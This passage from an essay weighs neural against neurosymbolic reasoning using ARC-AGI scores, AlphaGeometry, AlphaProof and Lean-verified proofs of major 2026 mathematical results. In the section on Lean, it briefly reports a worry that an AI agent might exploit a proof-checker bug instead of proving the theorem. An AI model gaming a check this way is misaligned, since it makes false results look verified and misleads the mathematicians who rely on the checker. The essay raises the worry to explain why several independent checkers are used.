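A collapse at that size may still need no special explanation. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes eight discs without an error 77 per cent of the time, ten discs 36 per cent of the time, and fifteen discs practically never. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a slip, and nobody would conclude that they had failed to understand the method. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same allowance for people who get lost in long sentences. A symbolic program does not make such slips,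 so the experiment did find a real difference between the models of 2025 and a machine that executes rules exactly. But it could not show that the models failed to grasp the rules, and their ability to write the program suggests that they did grasp them.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Both Apple studies tested older models. ARC-AGI, a series of tests built to measure how well a machine learns a new rule, is a better guide to the models of late 2026. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to give the largest shape the colour of a dot in the corner. Since each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to earlier ones is little help.

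*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason in text, scored 3 per cent on the second version of the test in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to the test's organisers, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The low score in 2025 therefore did not show that networks cannot learn new rules from a few examples.

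It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from practice with puzzles of this type. Small networks trained the way Lake and Baroni trained theirs depend heavily on such practice. In one experiment with visual grids, which Willkomm and colleagues cite, accuracy on three-step rules fell from 87 to 21 per cent when the researchers removed two-step combinations from the training. If large models were equally dependent on practice, they should do badly whenever the type of puzzle changes.

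The third version of the ARC-AGI test replaced the pairs of grids with interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when this version appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

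The low starting scores fit the view that networks need practice with each new kind of task, and the fast recovery suggests that large models need much less of it than the small ones did. The scores are strong evidence that the models behave correctly with new rules, but they don't show whether the models make errors in the same places people do. A model that solves every environment could still have a gap like the one Willkomm and colleagues found, which only a test designed to find it would reveal.

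## Do systems that prove theorems reason as networks or with symbolic help?

GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on the third ARC-AGI test with the adapted set-up than with the standard one, which suggests that the code around a network can matter a great deal. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this code the harness. It writes the model's prompts, runs outside tools, tracks intermediate results and calls the model again until the task is finished. A harness is an explicit, rule-following program, and so are the calculators, code interpreters and proof checkers it can run. Supporters of symbolic AI can therefore claim some of the credit for these systems' results. Mathematics is a good place to judge how much, because people can often tell which part of a system proposed a step and which part confirmed it.

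### The case for explicit symbolic parts

Marcus argues that networks need symbolic parts to reason reliably. When asked in May 2026 why he saw AI companies' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, Marcus (2026) replied that he saw it as "absolute vindication for what I have been arguing for the last 30 years". He had already called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance in AI since the language model.

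His argument is mainly about reliability. A language model writes each token because it is probable, and a probable step in a proof can still be invalid. A proof checker applies the same rules the same way every time. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that making networks larger is enough, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

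Marcus also cites experiments, including one in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* in which robots had to solve a puzzle with three blocks. A network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best network without a planner. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the networks always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. This is good evidence that a planner helps when somebody can write down the rules of the task, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because the systems differed in more than the planner.

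Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson favoured general methods over built-in knowledge. According to Scientific American, he told Nature that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element "is probably a mistake". LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Someone who agrees with them could argue that the network does the reasoning and the tools only calculate or check, as a referee can check a proof without having written it.

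Sutton's objection applies less to a proof checker than to an expert system. The core of a checker contains rules of logic but no advice about how to prove anything, so it does not limit a network to what its programmers knew. But Lean users also have Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people wrote by hand, and a system that relies on it uses human knowledge in symbolic form.

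The dispute can also be about what "symbolic" means. Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025) argue in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that language models are already symbolic systems because they manipulate words, which are symbols. Under that definition, every language model supports the symbolic side, regardless of experimental results. Marcus's claim is easier to test if it concerns separate components that follow explicit rules, such as Lean or a planner.

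### Symbolic engines in the search, 2024

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, divides the work between a language model and a symbolic engine. The engine has rules of geometry and derives whatever follows from the facts it is given. It gets stuck when a proof needs a point that the problem doesn't mention, because there are endlessly many points to choose from. The language model suggests one. A simple case is the theorem that a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC has equal angles at B and C:

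1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC and does not reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal.
4. If the engine had still been stuck, the model would have suggested another point.

The model learned from about 100 million artificial theorems. DeepMind's researchers made these by having the symbolic engine derive facts from random diagrams, then tracing which points each derivation required. The network's training therefore also depended on the symbolic engine.

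DeepMind tested several versions on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The trained network thus added eleven problems to the engine's fourteen, though some of those eleven may not have needed a network. Later that year, Sinha and colleagues combined the engine's methods with Wu's method, an older algebraic technique, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without using a neural network.

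AlphaProof, another DeepMind system of 2024, uses Lean in place of the geometry engine:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean's language.
2. A second network tried to prove or disprove each one. It proposed a step, and Lean either rejected the step or returned what remained to be proved. To show that n(n + 1) is always even, for instance, the network might propose separate cases for even and odd n, and Lean would return two smaller goals.
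3. Each proof that Lean accepted became training material, which helped the network with harder problems.
4. For the Olympiad of July 2024, people translated the problems by hand, and the network trained further on variations of them until it found proofs.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) cited the two systems as support for neurosymbolic AI. He was right about these systems, because neither could have searched for proofs, or trained as it did, without its symbolic part.

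### Proofs in ordinary language, 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested a language model on the new Olympiad problems under the contest's time limits. The models read the problems in ordinary language, worked through long chains of thought, and wrote their proofs in the same form. DeepMind's model followed several lines of thought in parallel before settling on an answer. OpenAI's had no tools or internet access. Human graders marked the proofs. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

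No symbolic engine proposed or checked a step while these models worked, so competition-level proofs do not require one. The results are weaker evidence about whether training requires symbolic help, because DeepMind had trained its model on theorem-proving data, and a network may learn to reason carefully from proofs that a checker has already filtered.

A third system, Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems that year, using Lean in its search, so neither approach did better in the contest. But Olympiad proofs usually fit on a few pages, which a grader can read in an hour. A checker is more useful when a proof is too long to read that quickly.

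### What Lean did in 2026

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Using several checkers became more urgent in 2026, when AI models turned out to be very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own correctness.

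Some systems in 2026 still use Lean as AlphaProof did. The Brief (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose steps and Lean verifies each one. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 conjectures from an encyclopaedia of number sequences, for a few hundred dollars a problem. In four of the year's most famous results, Lean played a different role or its role is harder to establish.

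| Result | What produced the proof | Lean's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, disproved in May | An internal OpenAI model | Checked the counterexample afterwards, in June |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proved in November | A start-up's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model | Certified the finished proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, proved in November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude | Checked the proof, which he released only as Lean code |
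| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, disproved in December | An internal OpenAI model | Checked one of two proofs |

**Unit distances.** Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model's patience impressed them. Most experts had tried to prove the conjecture, and few would have followed such a tedious path to a counterexample without some sign that it would work.

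Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the view that the network itself does the reasoning, because mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone had written it in Lean. But they saw only an edited version of the model's chain of thought, so they had limited evidence of how the model searched for the proof and what help it had.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a body of data. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, so its acceptance doesn't depend on the proof checker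 Lean. But a Lean certificate is the same whether Lean guided the whole search or only checked the finished proof, so it cannot show how much the network did alone.

The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released the claimed proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

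The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two comparison tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several checkers also accepted the proof.

The main ideas did not come from Lean. Alpöge chose a simpler problem whose solution seemed worth carrying over, and Claude worked out much of what followed, including mathematics outside Alpöge's expertise. Human guidance mattered too. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier attempt in which a staff member challenged Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem.

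Still, Lean almost certainly did more than check a finished text. Even at one mistake per million lines, Claude's 17 million lines would have contained about 17 mistakes. Lean rejects a proof with a single mistake, so someone or something had to repair whatever it rejected. Attempts to write the proof out for people also show how much depends on the code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with several AI models, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Five days after the release, Anthropic's Luke Sernau and colleagues, again with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, but the shorter version is still a Lean proof.

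**Exotic spheres.** Under the smooth Poincaré conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. OpenAI's model disproved this in two ways. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper distinguishes the new spheres by a quantity derived from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations. The Lean theorem establishes that one such sphere exists, but it does not cover the accompanying papers' further results, such as that there are infinitely many. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), the Lean files contain about 328,000 lines.

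The lead paper builds on "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, regrets that this route has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invites people to have their AIs work on one. If the argument stands, it will be a research-level proof that a model wrote in ordinary mathematical language and whose acceptance did not depend on a proof checker. If it fails where the Lean-checked route succeeded, it will be a good example for Marcus's argument that networks need symbolic help.

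### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof published with a paper may not follow the paper's argument. Torres describes an October 2026 study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the network's written reasoning was valid, which is what a connectionist would want to know.

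OpenAI's larger release that month gives a limited view of a model's work without a checker. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a broad range of results from an internal model, and Torres cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. Only some came with Lean proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". An independent count of how many of those proofs are correct would be very useful, since it would measure what the model can do when Lean has not filtered its results.

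Some mathematicians now use Lean to check results they have already found, and wait for the check to finish before publishing. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on fluid equations, made three results public with Lean-checked proofs and held back another because its check had not finished.

### A symbolic program with no network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach and used no neural network. Their paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a purely symbolic program for the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each example input grid into its output grid. The search is evolutionary, meaning it varies its better candidates and keeps the improvements. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement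 and counting guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Anyone can read the program it finds and see why it gave its answer. Its score is far below GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly perfect one, but it shows that symbolic programs can handle some rules their authors never saw.

AlexNot scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the network that won the 2025 contest. NVARC alone had scored about 24 per cent on the private test in 2025. Case and Danger conclude that the combination is better than either part. That is plausible, because two very different methods should fail on different puzzles. But the two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the gain. Adding a second network to NVARC might also have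 raised the score. Case and Danger do not want a return to purely symbolic AI, and they acknowledge that Claude models, which are also networks, helped with the code.

### Work that no checker can judge

Proofs suit neurosymbolic systems unusually well because a program can check whether a proof is correct. Most research cannot be checked this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of Epoch's standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2.

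The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Lean could not catch these faults because they are not mistakes in logic. The study therefore gives little support to the hope that symbolic tools will make networks reliable in general, at least until somebody can write rules for what makes a finding important. It also gives little support to the view that networks reason well without symbolic help. If a network that helps to settle famous conjectures cannot judge its own first attempts, some of its success in mathematics may be due to working on problems whose answers can be checked.

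### Taking the tools away

Much of the disagreement comes from treating reliability and reasoning as one thing. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a valid proof. If the model makes 300 attempts and Lean picks out any valid ones, the chance of ending with a proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Lean contributes no ideas, so the connectionist is right that the network found the proof. Marcus is also right that the symbolic part made the system reliable, because nobody could have relied on the network's attempts without it.

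An experiment could separate these contributions by giving one model the same unsolved problems, and the same amount of computing, under different conditions:

| Condition | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| The model writes one proof, with no tools | The network can reason reliably by itself |
| The model writes many proofs, and Lean selects the valid ones at the end | The network can find proofs but cannot always recognise them |
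| The model sees Lean's objections as it works | Lean helps to find proofs, if this score is well above the previous one |
| Lean's search runs with simple hand-written suggestions in place of the model | The problems did not need a network |

Graders would have to judge proofs from the first condition without knowing their source. A code interpreter should be treated the same way, since a model that can run programs may test a thousand cases before it tries to prove anything. AlphaGeometry's tests came close to this design. They covered the engine alone and with different sources of suggestions, but the only language model tested without the engine was GPT-4, which lacked AlphaGeometry's training. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores compare set-ups but do not show which feature of the adapted one helped.

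A separate experiment is needed to test whether networks need symbolic help during training. Two copies of a network could learn from the same problems, one rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts and the other for proofs that human graders or another network accept. If only the first became good at proofs, symbolic help would have been necessary in training, even for a model that later worked without tools.

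If a network without symbolic help clearly outperformed systems that have it, that would refute the claim that reliable reasoning needs separate symbolic components. Fodor and Pylyshyn's position could still hold, because there might be symbols in the network's activity or in the chain of thought it writes and rereads.
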